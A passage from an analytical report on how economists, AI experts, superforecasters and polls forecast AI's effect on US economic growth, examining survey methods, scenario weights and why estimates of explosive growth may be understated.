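|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 1.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Slow | – | 2.0% | – | – | 2.0% | – |
| Moderate | – | 2.6% | – | – | 2.8% | – |
| Rapid | 1.2% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 7.0% |

Every central forecast in the table is within the incremental range. Even the 3.5% forecast for rapid progress is lower than average US growth from 1992 to 2001, as Karger and colleagues note. Still, they calculate that GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion with rapid progress, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion in the unconditional forecast.

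The forecasts for rapid progress depend somewhat on how the researchers weighted the sample. Without the extra weight for experienced and North American economists, the median for 2045–49 would be 4.0% instead of 3.5%.

The other groups forecast higher growth than economists did for 2045–49 in the rapid-progress scenario. The median forecast was 4.0% for superforecasters, 4.5% for the public and 5.3% for AI experts. The AI experts disagreed with one another much more than the economists did. A quarter of them expected growth of 3.1% or less and another quarter expected 10% or more, while the middle half of economists' forecasts ran from 3.0% to 4.5%.

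Economists in LEAP gave rapid progress twice as much probability, but their median forecast for 2025–29 was the same 2.5%. Their 90th percentile was 5.0% instead of 4.0%, and their median for 2045–49 was 3.0%. Greater confidence in rapid AI progress seems to have raised their 90th percentile more than their median, at least for this decade.

### Why the forecast barely moves

Multiplying the average weight of each scenario by the median growth forecast for 2025–29 gives

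0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

This matches the unconditional forecast, so economists' answers are consistent with each other. Most of the 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress is for moderate progress, which they expect to bring growth of only 2.6%. Compared with a world where slow progress is certain, the 47% chance of moderate progress adds about 0.3 percentage points to average growth, and the 14% chance of rapid progress adds about 0.2.

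Comparing the forecast with recent growth also understates AI's expected effect. If AI progress is slow, economists expect growth to fall to 2.0%. One explained that productivity growth had already slowed and immigration was falling, so a forecast without much help from AI should be lower than past growth. On this view, AI mostly offsets a slowdown that would otherwise happen.

The average would be much higher if economists expected much faster growth under rapid progress. The next table changes only the growth rate in that scenario and keeps economists' weights and their forecasts for the other two. Two of the rates come from the extreme scenario in the paper by Korinek and colleagues.

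| Growth under rapid progress | Average across the three scenarios |
|---|---|
| 3.3%, the economists' median | 2.5% |
| 6.9%, the extreme scenario's six-year average | 3.0% |
| 15%, the extreme scenario's final year | 4.1% |
| 30%, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth | 6.2% |

With 15%, the average would rise to the top of the incremental range, even though economists would still give an 86% chance to scenarios in which they expect growth of 2.6% or less. The low unconditional forecast therefore depends on economists believing both that rapid progress is unlikely and that it would not speed up growth much.

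The calculation is approximate because it combines average weights with median growth forecasts. For the AI experts' forecasts for 2045–49, it gives 3.7%, but their median unconditional forecast was 3.0%. As in Ruth's case, a small chance of very fast growth hardly changes the median.

The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth period runs from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, so it ends before AI has to reach the level described. Part of that period had also passed before anyone answered, so the forecast of 3.3% average annual growth under rapid progress implies a sharper acceleration than it seems to. If the economy grew by 2% a year in 2025 and 2026, it would need to grow by about 4.2% a year for the next three years to reach that average.

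The forecasts for 2045–49 are harder to interpret because the scenarios don't specify what happens to AI after 2030. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 in every case and was unsure only about the timing. Another thought AI's abilities in 2030 would only set a minimum for 2050. For people who think this way, the gap between the slow and rapid forecasts is a poor measure of how much AI matters.

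The survey also left out the years from 2030 to 2044. An economist who expected growth of 15% in the late 2030s could still answer 3% for 2045–49 if she thought the boom would be over by then. One respondent wrote that growth in the late 2040s would be much lower if industries had finished adopting AI by 2045 than if they were still adopting it. The $54.7 trillion figure excludes any such boom because Karger and colleagues assumed that growth moves in a straight line between the two forecasts.

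### The reasons economists gave

Respondents also explained their forecasts in writing. Economists' most common reason for expecting only modest growth from powerful AI was that it would spread slowly and unevenly. Several compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. One wrote that the typical manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity, but expected AI to spread faster. Another also expected a shorter delay, because most companies can use AI over the internet without building much themselves.

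Economists pointed to physical limits on growth, including shortages of energy and chips and the years it takes to build data centres, power stations and robot factories. They also expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, climate damage and political instability to offset some of AI's benefits. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth above 10%, since none ever has.

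One of the more sceptical economists argued that GDP would leave out part of the gain from AI. Many uses of chatbots are free, and if AI makes medical diagnoses cheaper, the measured value of that work may fall. The economist also thought that AI's profits would go to too few people for consumer demand to keep up with what the economy could produce.

A further reason may be that people would work less. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median economist expected output per hour to grow by 4.0% a year in 2045–49, but GDP by only 3.5%. This implies that total hours worked would shrink by roughly 0.5% a year, although the productivity figure covers only the nonfarm business sector. Economists also expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 in that scenario.

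Economists' median forecasts for TFP growth in 2025–29 were 1.0% a year with slow AI progress, 1.5% with moderate progress and 2.0% with rapid progress. The moderate and rapid forecasts are half a point and one point above the slow one, which is similar to the larger results from Acemoglu's formula, such as those of Aghion and Bunel. Most economists in the survey seem to have treated even AI that outperforms people at most work as an unusually useful technology. They did not forecast the feedback loops that produce explosive growth in other models.

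Slow adoption and construction delays are good reasons to expect modest growth before 2030, but they are weaker reasons for the late 2040s. If AI takes two decades to spread, as some earlier technologies did, then the AI of 2030 should have a large effect by 2045–49. Yet the median growth forecast in the rapid-progress scenario rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%. An ageing population could still be holding back growth by then. The lack of any precedent for growth above 10% is weaker evidence against it in this scenario, because machines that outperform people at most mental and physical work would also be unprecedented.

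Respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh every obstacle. Some doubted that American GDP would still mean much. They wondered whether it would include output from outer space, or whether the United States would still exist.

Others feared a catastrophe. Respondents were to enter −100% if they thought human economic activity would cease. One economist saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2050 and so entered −100% as the 10th percentile. The economist entered 20% growth for the best case, in which everyone has all the material goods they want. A superforecaster who also entered −100% put the chance of AGI by 2050 above 50%, and the chance of human extinction at 40% if AGI arrived. Together, these estimates imply a risk of extinction above 20%.

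### The probability of growth above 10%

To show the full range of opinion, Karger and colleagues estimated a probability distribution from each respondent's three percentiles, then averaged these into a pooled distribution for each group. The table shows how much of each group's probability was at the extremes for 2045–49.

| Group | Below zero, unconditional | Below zero, rapid progress | Above 10%, unconditional | Above 10%, rapid progress |
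|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 7.2% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 3.8% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 5.8% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| General public | 5.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

By this estimate, economists think the economy is eight times as likely to shrink over 2045–49 as to grow by more than 10% a year. Shrinking here means that the economy would be smaller at the start of 2050 than it was five years earlier, which is worse than an ordinary recession. In the rapid-progress scenario, they consider the two outcomes about equally likely.

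For 2025–29, the economists' pooled probability of growth above 10% is 1.5% under rapid progress and rounds to zero unconditionally. Their probability of growth below zero is 3.5% under rapid progress and 4.9% unconditionally.

Most of the 0.9% chance that economists give to growth above 10% in 2045–49 comes from the rapid scenario. They put the chance of rapid progress at 14% and the chance of such growth in that scenario at 5.0%, which multiply to 0.7%. The slow and moderate scenarios account for the remaining 0.2 percentage points.

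The pooled probability of 5.0% is an average, and economists differed on how likely growth above 10% was. Under rapid progress, a quarter of them gave a 90th percentile of 10% or higher, which means that each saw at least a 10% chance of growth that fast. This quarter accounts for at least half of the 5.0%.

Davidson's 30% chance of explosive growth, also conditional on advanced AI, is much higher. But it covers world output over the whole century, while the survey covers American output in one five-year period. The different periods could explain some of the gap, particularly if a boom came before 2045 or after 2050.

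### What three percentiles can hide

The pooled figures probably understate the chance of extreme growth. Two hypothetical economists, Nina and Paul, illustrate why. Both expect growth of around 2.5% in 2025–29. Paul thinks explosive growth is impossible, while Nina gives a 5% chance to average growth of 30% a year. Their beliefs are otherwise identical.

| | Paul | Nina |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.0% | 1.0% |
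| 50th percentile | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 90th percentile | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Average growth | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| True probability of growth above 10% | About 0% | 5% |
| Probability of growth above 10% on a fitted normal curve | About 0% | About 0% |

Nina's average is 1.4 percentage points higher than Paul's, but their three percentiles are almost the same. If both rounded to the nearest half a percentage point, only their 90th percentiles would differ, by half a point. A reader would think Nina was slightly less certain than Paul and have no reason to suspect that she took explosive growth seriously.

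Karger and colleagues then fitted a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, to each person's answers. This curve gives very little probability to values far from its centre. When fitted to Nina's three percentiles, it gives growth above 10% a chance of less than one in ten million, although she believes the chance is one in 20.

The curve is also a poor fit for people who fear a catastrophe. No bell curve can represent the views of an economist who sees a 10% chance that all economic activity ends and otherwise expects growth of between 2% and 20%. Anyone who gives extinction a 5% chance has the same problem as Nina, because that 5% lies entirely below the 10th percentile.

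The published figures show signs of this loss. AI experts gave the rapid-progress scenario an average probability of 16.1%, and in that scenario their pooled probability of growth above 10% in 2025–29 was 3.5%. Multiplying the two gives about 0.6%, so their unconditional probability should be roughly that or higher, but the curves fitted to their unconditional answers give 0.0%. For economists, the same multiplication gives 0.2%, and the fitted curves also give 0.0%.

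Karger and colleagues also capped the pooled distributions at 10% so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate their measures of uncertainty. They acknowledge that some experts forecast growth well above the cap. Their published tail figures give the total probability of growth above 10%, without distinguishing 11% from 30%. The survey therefore gives no probability for explosive growth by Davidson's definition.

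Their checks for inconsistent answers would not have found Nina's hidden 5% either. They compared each person's unconditional forecast with the weighted average of that person's three conditional forecasts, much like the calculation above, but questioned the answer only if the two differed by more than five times the unconditional forecast. For someone with an unconditional forecast of 2.5%, the weighted average would have to be above 15%. To reach that with the economists' typical weights and their forecasts for the other scenarios, forecast growth under rapid progress would have to exceed 90% a year.

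The researchers also asked experts to recheck central growth forecasts above 30% or below −2%, in case these were typing errors. All the checks together lowered the economists' median growth forecast for 2025–29 under rapid progress only from 3.5% to 3.3%, though a few people could have withdrawn extreme forecasts without moving the median much.

Three quarters of economists gave an unconditional 90th percentile of 6.9% or lower for growth in 2045–49. Each of them therefore saw at most a 10% chance of growth above 6.9%, which includes any chance of explosive growth. Their answers don't show how much of that 10% they would assign to explosive growth.

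## Why economists disagree, and how far the survey can be trusted

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth range from less than 0.1 percentage points to about 30. The economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 of them in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues quote him but drew the opposite conclusion from their survey.

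If Cunningham is right, news about AI's abilities should bring economists' forecasts closer together. But if the explanation from Karger and colleagues is correct, one economist could still expect 3% growth and another 8%, even after AI had reached every marker of the rapid scenario.

### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

The assumptions Cunningham lists beside each forecast give his view some support. Goldman Sachs assumed in 2023 that AI could do office tasks up to level 4 on a 7-point scale of difficulty, and forecast 1.5 extra percentage points of growth a year. Korinek and Suh assumed that AI would be able to do all work within 20 years, and forecast growth of 18%. Cunningham thinks economists disagree much less about how fast AI will spread, or how easily its services can replace people's. Three of the five requests for new research in his conference notes, *The Curve & Economic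 Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025), concern AI's capabilities.

But two of the forecasts on the list assume similarly capable AI and reach very different results. In 2023 Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assumed that AI would make office workers 30% more productive, and that their work was 60% of the economy. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 18% over ten years. Acemoglu assumed a similar labour saving, 27%, but got a gain of 0.66%, which is 27 times smaller. Different estimates of the share of work that AI can help with explain a factor of three. Another factor of eight comes from two economic inputs, Acemoglu's assumption that using AI is profitable in only 23% of the tasks it can help with and his allowance for costs other than labour.

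The list also makes the disagreement look wider than it is. Korinek and Suh's 18% assumes full automation and is a total growth rate rather than an addition to growth. The 30% comes from an Epoch AI model whose lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) uses a similar range to calculate a gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035, but part of that gap is the difference between the model's result and what Erdil himself expects.

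The 14 forecasts are not independent either. IMF economists reused three of Acemoglu's inputs in their forecast for Europe, and the Bank for International Settlements took its assumed productivity boost partly from Goldman Sachs.

### How the survey splits the disagreement

A survey can separate the two questions because the same people answer both. Karger and colleagues took each respondent's probability of rapid progress and their percentile forecasts for growth, with and without the assumption of rapid progress. From these they inferred what each person must expect if progress is slow or moderate, which they treated as a single scenario. They then pooled the forecasts and divided their variance, a measure of spread, into four parts.

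They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 40% | 10% |
| Growth with rapid progress | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Growth otherwise | 2.0% | 2.4% |

Each economist is also somewhat unsure about growth within a given scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points under rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise.

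Pooled together, the two give rapid progress a 25% chance. They expect growth of 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.2% without it, a gap of about 5.4 points. The pooled 7.6% is closer to A's forecast because A gives rapid progress four times as much probability as B. The variance that comes from disagreement about AI is

variance of the two probabilities × gap² = 0.15² × 5.4² ≈ 0.65

The 0.15 is how far each forecaster's probability is from the average of 0.25. Total variance is about 6.05, so disagreement about AI accounts for 11% of it. The table shows the example alongside the survey's results for GDP growth.

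| Source of variance | Example | Economists, 2025–29 | Economists, 2045–49 | AI experts, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

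Only the two rows on disagreement are relevant to Cunningham's claim. A and B disagree mostly about AI. In the economists' 2025–29 forecasts, disagreement about growth within a scenario is more than fifty times as large as disagreement about which scenario will occur. But more than four fifths of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

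Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, a blog post that calls the survey's results the "best set of estimates we have", quotes a summary that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities. But 4.9 percentage points of that are individual uncertainty, and only 0.3 points are disagreement.

### How much the split proves

The formula multiplies disagreement about AI by the square of the growth gap between scenarios. If economists expect AI to make little difference to growth, even wide disagreement about AI produces little variance. The published figures imply a gap of only about one percentage point for 2025–29. If the gap were five points and the probabilities stayed the same, disagreement about AI would produce 25 times as much variance. At a little over seven points, it would produce about as much variance as disagreement about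 growth within a scenario.

So the two conclusions may both be right but apply to different people. Among those who think very capable AI would bring growth of 15% or 30%, forecasts depend heavily on whether and when they expect it to arrive. Most of the economists in the survey don't expect growth close to that, so their forecasts depend little on when it arrives.

Counting slow and moderate progress as one scenario also hides some disagreement about AI, since economists' probabilities for slow progress differ more than those for rapid progress. But their growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress are only 0.6 points apart, so by a rough calculation the hidden disagreement is about 1 of the 16.1 percentage points.

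The rapid scenario is a bigger problem because it has no upper limit. One respondent may imagine AI that only just qualifies, while another imagines AI far beyond any human expert. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, and that each scenario combines mental work with robotics. They reply that respondents' written explanations were fairly consistent, with those who departed from the descriptions mostly assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

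That is a reasonable defence of the results for 2025–29, but it doesn't cover the later period. An economist who expects AI to stall after 2030 and one who expects it to improve for another 15 years can give identical scenario weights. If they then forecast different growth for 2045–49, the method counts this as disagreement about economics. Among AI experts, the share of variance attributed to disagreement about economics rises from 14.3% for 2025–29 to 31.1% for 2045–49, and some of the increase is probably disagreement about AI after 2030.

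The researchers also left out people whose answers implied a negative variance for the slow-or-moderate scenario, which is impossible. This happens when someone's unconditional range is too narrow to fit their forecast for rapid progress. Nina, who gives a 5% chance to growth of 30%, would be left out if she expected that growth only under rapid progress, because a bell curve fitted to her unconditional percentiles gives almost no probability to growth that high. The rule removed 7% of economists' GDP forecasts for 2025–29, 16% for 2045–49, and around 40% of the public's for both periods. People whose growth forecasts depend heavily on AI are the most likely to be left out, so the rule probably makes disagreement about AI look less important than it is.

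Still, two simpler comparisons support the same conclusion as the full calculation. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability had only slightly higher unconditional growth forecasts than the rest. LEAP's economists gave rapid progress twice the probability, but their median growth forecast for 2025–29 was the same. Karger and colleagues are probably right about this decade and about economists like those who answered the survey, but their evidence about the 2040s is much weaker.

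### Who answered

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) finished the survey. After checking whether each met their criteria, they kept 121, including 69 of the 90 economists who finished. Their lists of people at AI companies and think tanks contained about 2,800 names at most, so they must have invited at least 2,000 economists, of whom fewer than one in 20 finished.

A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who answered think differently from those who didn't. The researchers corrected for experience and location, but not for academic standing. Only 10% of the economists who took part had more than 10,000 citations, compared with 26% of those invited. Of those who took part, 63% had never published in one of the five leading economics journals, compared with 44% of those invited. Only two respondents came from the well-known group, so the survey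 can't show what the profession's most prominent members think.

Those missing economists may well be more cautious. Giving extra weight to experienced and North American respondents lowered the growth forecast for the rapid scenario, and correcting for academic standing might lower it further. People willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI may also be unusually interested in AI, and perhaps more impressed by it. The researchers had no measure of that interest, so they could not correct for it.

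People at AI companies were even less likely to respond. Up to 2,200 were contacted, and 30 finished the survey. The sample therefore probably contains few people who hold the views collected in OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of growth of 10% to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop takes this to mean 100% annual growth, though a doubling could take several years. Amodei and Douglas work for a company that gains if people expect a lot from AI, but they also see new systems before the public does.

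Karger and colleagues concede that their sample may lack the most extreme views. This matters less for the economists' median than for the AI experts' results and the dispute with Cunningham, whose list includes the kind of forecast that is scarce in the survey.

### The chart on the screen

The survey showed respondents a chart of past growth while they entered their forecasts. People asked for a number tend to stay close to one they have just seen, a bias called anchoring. Karger and colleagues suggest anchoring as one possible reason why even their AI experts forecast less growth than some people in the industry do.

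Anchoring could have raised some unconditional forecasts, because the last point on the chart was 2.4%, higher than most official forecasts for the period. It would more likely have lowered forecasts under rapid progress, because the chart included no economy with machines that outperform people at most work. If so, anchoring would also have narrowed the gap between scenarios and reduced the measured importance of disagreement about AI.

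Using past growth as a guide isn't necessarily a bias, though. It is relevant evidence because previous technologies never pushed US growth far from its usual range, and many economists cited it as a reason for their forecasts. Hiding the chart from a random half of respondents would show how much of their caution came from seeing it.

The scenario question also gave economists an anchor, the earlier panel's expected split of votes. On average, they gave moderate progress 47.4%, almost exactly the panel's 47.9%. But they gave slow progress 38.6%, well above the panel's 29.8%, so they didn't simply copy the numbers.

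### Have the scenario weights aged?

The scenarios describe the end of 2030, but some of their markers can already be compared with what AI could do by late 2026.

AI has clearly passed the slow scenario's marker for software, since by late 2026 the best systems often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The marker for the moderate scenario is that AI can complete almost all jobs of up to five days, or about 40 working hours. In May 2026, the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took people 3.1 hours, so that length would have to double just under four times to reach 40 hours. The task length METR measures at a 50% success rate had been doubling about every three months since early 2024. At that pace, the 80% measure would reach 40 hours in about a year, and at a quarter of that pace, in early 2030. "Almost all" is a stricter standard than 80%, but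 progress would still have to slow a great deal for software to end the decade in the slow scenario.

Research has also moved beyond the slow scenario, in which AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In *AI in 2040*, an Epoch AI podcast episode, one speaker said it would not be that surprising if, within five years, AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A proof found with AI followed in November 2026.

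But mathematicians don't need laboratories, so even a famous proof is only weak evidence that AI will be able to do what the moderate or rapid scenario describes by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells or parts for fusion reactors. In the rapid scenario, it produces cancer cures and revolutionary materials for storing energy.

Robotics should be considered separately. Driverless taxis still can't go everywhere a human driver can, so cars have not yet reached the moderate marker. Better software helps household robots too, but to load a dishwasher they also need hands that can grip a wet glass in an unfamiliar kitchen.

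Together, these comparisons should lower the probability of slow progress. Most of the difference should probably go to moderate progress, because the rapid scenario also requires robots that outperform people. But a panel that cared mainly about mental work might choose rapid progress even if robots didn't meet that requirement.

Growth forecasts need not rise by nearly as much. The next table keeps Karger and colleagues' median growth forecast for each scenario and changes only the weights. The third row is invented.

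| Weights (slow, moderate, rapid) | Average growth, 2025–29 | Average growth, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| 39%, 47%, 14% (main survey) | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 25%, 50%, 20% (LEAP, scaled to total 100%) | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| 10%, 50%, 40% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 3.3% | 3.5% |

Even if economists were certain of rapid progress, their growth forecasts would rise by less than a percentage point for either period. To forecast much faster growth, they would have to change their minds about what capable AI does to the economy, and the recent evidence is mixed. AI's abilities improved enormously between 2024 and 2026 without an obvious break in GDP growth, which fits the view that new technology takes a long time to raise output. But the same speaker in the Epoch AI episode thought AI was spreading "extraordinarily fast" and that the expected roadblocks had not appeared. If adoption is that fast, the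 economists' main reason for expecting modest growth is weaker.

### How good are the forecasters?

Superforecasters earned the title mostly on geopolitical questions. Most of those in the survey had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament. Researchers have found that such people stay accurate from year to year, but that doesn't guarantee they are good at forecasting AI.

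An earlier tournament, the 2022 XPT, suggests that they were too cautious about it. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares participants' forecasts with the figures Epoch AI used in a model of AI progress.

| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (estimate for 2023) | $35 million (forecast for 2024) | $60 million (forecast for 2024) |
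| Yearly growth in that cost | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |

The superforecasters' figure for 2024 was just over half of what Epoch AI estimated a developer had already spent in 2023. The other two rows are weaker evidence, since they compare forecasts with estimates instead of outcomes. But Todd's comparison, which did use outcomes, also found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts had. The 45% they assigned to slow progress, the highest of any group in the main survey, therefore deserves less trust than the name "superforecaster" suggests.

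Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on productivity are harder to score. The best-known estimates date from 2023 and 2024 and cover about ten years, so nobody can check them properly until the 2030s. An economist who was too cautious about AI's abilities may still be right about growth, because the two forecasts depend on different things.

Karger and colleagues did ask some questions that can be answered sooner. Respondents forecast how much US GDP and output per hour would grow between the last quarter of 2025 and the last quarter of 2026, and what the leading AI company's annual revenue would be at the end of 2026. Official figures and company reports should provide all three answers in early 2027. One year of data can't reveal much about the 2040s, but it could show whether respondents who underestimated AI revenue also underestimated economic growth.

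## What opinion polls, official projections and interest rates add

The survey by Karger and colleagues includes almost none of the profession's best-known members, but they vote regularly in polls run by the University of Chicago's Clark Center. Its American and European panels include Acemoglu, Angus Deaton and Olivier Blanchard. In a poll titled *AI and Productivity Growth*, the Clark Center asked the American panel whether it agreed that using AI over the next ten years would bring "a substantial increase in the growth rates of real per capita income" in America and Western Europe over the following two decades. The poll can be dated to 2023 because one panellist took the two decades to be 2033 to 2053. Eighteen economists agreed, 19 were uncertain and one, William Nordhaus, disagreed. The European panel voted on the same statement, and 17 agreed, 21 were uncertain and one disagreed.

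In late 2025 the centre asked both panels about a similar statement that put the increase "over the next ten years". The table combines the 2023 votes with the later results from the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*. Each vote is weighted by the panellist's reported confidence, which has a maximum of 10.

| Panel | Period of faster growth | Agree or strongly agree | Uncertain | Disagree or strongly disagree |
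|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2023 | About 2033–53 | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| Europe, 2023 | About 2033–53 | 42% | 53% | 5% |
| US, late 2025 | About 2025–35 | 46% | 47% | 8% |
| Europe, late 2025 | About 2025–35 | 44% | 50% | 6% |

The results barely changed, although the later statement requires growth to pick up much sooner. The panels may have become more optimistic about AI, or the votes may not depend much on the dates in the question. Some of the panellists were also different.

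### Why the votes are not scenario weights

The American panel's 46% is a share of votes, not a probability, and a vote to agree is weak evidence of how much growth the voter expects. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page defines an effect as substantial if it is large enough to make "a difference that matters for the behavior involved". The definition includes no growth figure, so panellists have to choose their own.

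Two of them gave the Clark Center figures in late 2025. Blanchard thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Ricardo Reis expected 0.6 to 1.3 points. An extra half point on top of 2% growth gives 2.5%, which is also the median forecast in the survey by Karger and colleagues. Someone who expected 30% growth would also agree with the statement. Antonio Fatás expected somewhat higher growth but doubted that the increase would be substantial.

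Panellists also measured the increase from different starting points. In the first European poll, John Vickers assumed the increase was relative to a world without AI. Jan Eeckhout was certain of more growth by that standard but unsure whether growth would exceed the rates of past decades. Both voted to agree. If growth would otherwise slow to 1.5% and AI kept it at 2%, Vickers could count that as an increase, while someone comparing it with the past would see no change.

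"Uncertain" covers an even wider range of opinions. In the first American poll, Eric Maskin chose it because he was unsure about the timing, though he thought AI would most likely bring a very substantial increase eventually. Richard Thaler also chose it, commenting "Seems unlikely but who knows?" The two could have assigned very different probabilities to faster growth.

The confidence scores don't supply the missing probabilities. Caroline Hoxby voted "uncertain" with a confidence of 10, explaining that she was confident the matter was uncertain. The scores also affect how much each vote counts in the weighted results. Nicholas Bloom, whose research on the difficulty of finding ideas is used in many growth models, was the only European to disagree in 2023. His was one of 39 votes, or 2.6%, but his confidence of 10 gave it 5% of the weighted result.

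Ruth, who gives explosive growth a one-in-five chance, could honestly vote to disagree, just like someone who thought it impossible.

A second statement in the 2023 polls gives slightly more evidence about the extremes. Panellists voted on whether AI would raise growth substantially more over those two decades than the internet had over the previous two. Of the 77 who voted across both panels, 13 agreed, 56 were uncertain and eight disagreed. Explosive growth would easily exceed the internet's effect, so anyone who thought it likely by the early 2050s should have agreed. Few did, but the 56 who were uncertain could have given explosive growth almost any probability below about a half.

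### Polls that named a growth rate

The Centre for Macroeconomics and the Centre for Economic Policy Research came closer to asking economists for a forecast in a May 2023 poll. Ilzetzki and Jain (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economy*, report that 64% of the European economists who answered expected AI to bring global growth to between 4% and 6% a year over the coming decade. The other 36% expected no significant effect, so no respondent expected growth above 6%.

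Ilzetzki and Jain put average world growth over the past few decades at 4%, so the lower end of the range is no increase and the upper end is two points higher. The range sounds high beside forecasts for the United States because those start from a lower growth rate. Robert Kollmann, one of the panellists, thought AI might add about 0.5 points, which would put world growth at 4.5%, inside the range. The poll had only 27 respondents, most of whom stressed how unsure they were. Reis, who also took part, called "not confident" the most relevant part of his answer.

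More recent polls have again described growth in words instead of numbers. In October 2026 the Financial Times published the views of 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe. Of these, 54% expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significant growth and productivity from AI within ten years, according to *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The article also cites World Bank figures showing that global productivity growth fell from 1.4% a year in the 2000s to about 0.8% in the 2020s. Many economists would call a return to 1.4% significant, though it would only restore the pace of the 2000s.

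In a September 2026 essay on AI and growth, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas called growth above 10% in advanced economies "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They considered 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, which would be unusually fast and is at or just above the top of the incremental range. They give explosive growth very little weight even though they describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI.

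### What a baseline projection leaves out

Most official projections of US growth, including those from the Congressional Budget Office, the Federal Reserve and the IMF, are near 2% a year. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports that the 2.5% growth forecast in the survey by Karger and colleagues is slightly higher than nearly all government and private projections.

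A projection of this kind is usually a single path, because a government that wants to estimate its tax revenue needs one set of numbers to work with. How much room the path leaves for explosive growth depends on what the number represents. Suppose an agency publishes a projection of 2.0% and privately expects 1.8% unless AI causes explosive growth of 30%. If the 2.0% is an average over every possible future, the agency can be giving explosive growth a probability of only 0.7%:

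(2.0 − 1.8) ÷ (30 − 1.8) ≈ 0.007

If the number is a median or the most likely outcome, the probability of explosive growth could be far higher, as in Ruth's case. A baseline therefore gives no probability of explosive growth, and reading that as zero is a mistake.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters reports some probabilities, but they are little help here. Chinn (2026), in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*, sums up the latest edition as continued growth with a low probability of negative growth. That is the chance that output will fall in the near future, not the chance that AI will greatly speed up growth.

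Official forecasters have some reason to keep their projections near 2%. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board found only small effects of AI on productivity growth so far (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). They attribute most of the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, though adoption is growing quickly. They finished most of the analysis in June 2026, so it covers little of what AI has done since.

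AI can also raise growth projections for the next year or two without making anyone more productive, because building data centres counts as investment. A forecaster who raises next year's growth rate for this reason is not predicting anything about growth in the 2040s. In February 2026 the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook* reported that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google planned to spend up to $670 billion on AI infrastructure that year. It noted that if the companies mainly bid up the price of scarce components, spending would rise much more than real investment. Carollo and colleagues found higher prices for data-centre inputs such as memory chips.

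Some private forecasts are higher than the official ones, but their conditions matter. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Gad Levanon expects growth to average 3% to 4% through 2031 if there is no recession. If he also thought a recession fairly likely, his forecast allowing for that risk would be lower, perhaps not far from 2.5%.

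### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

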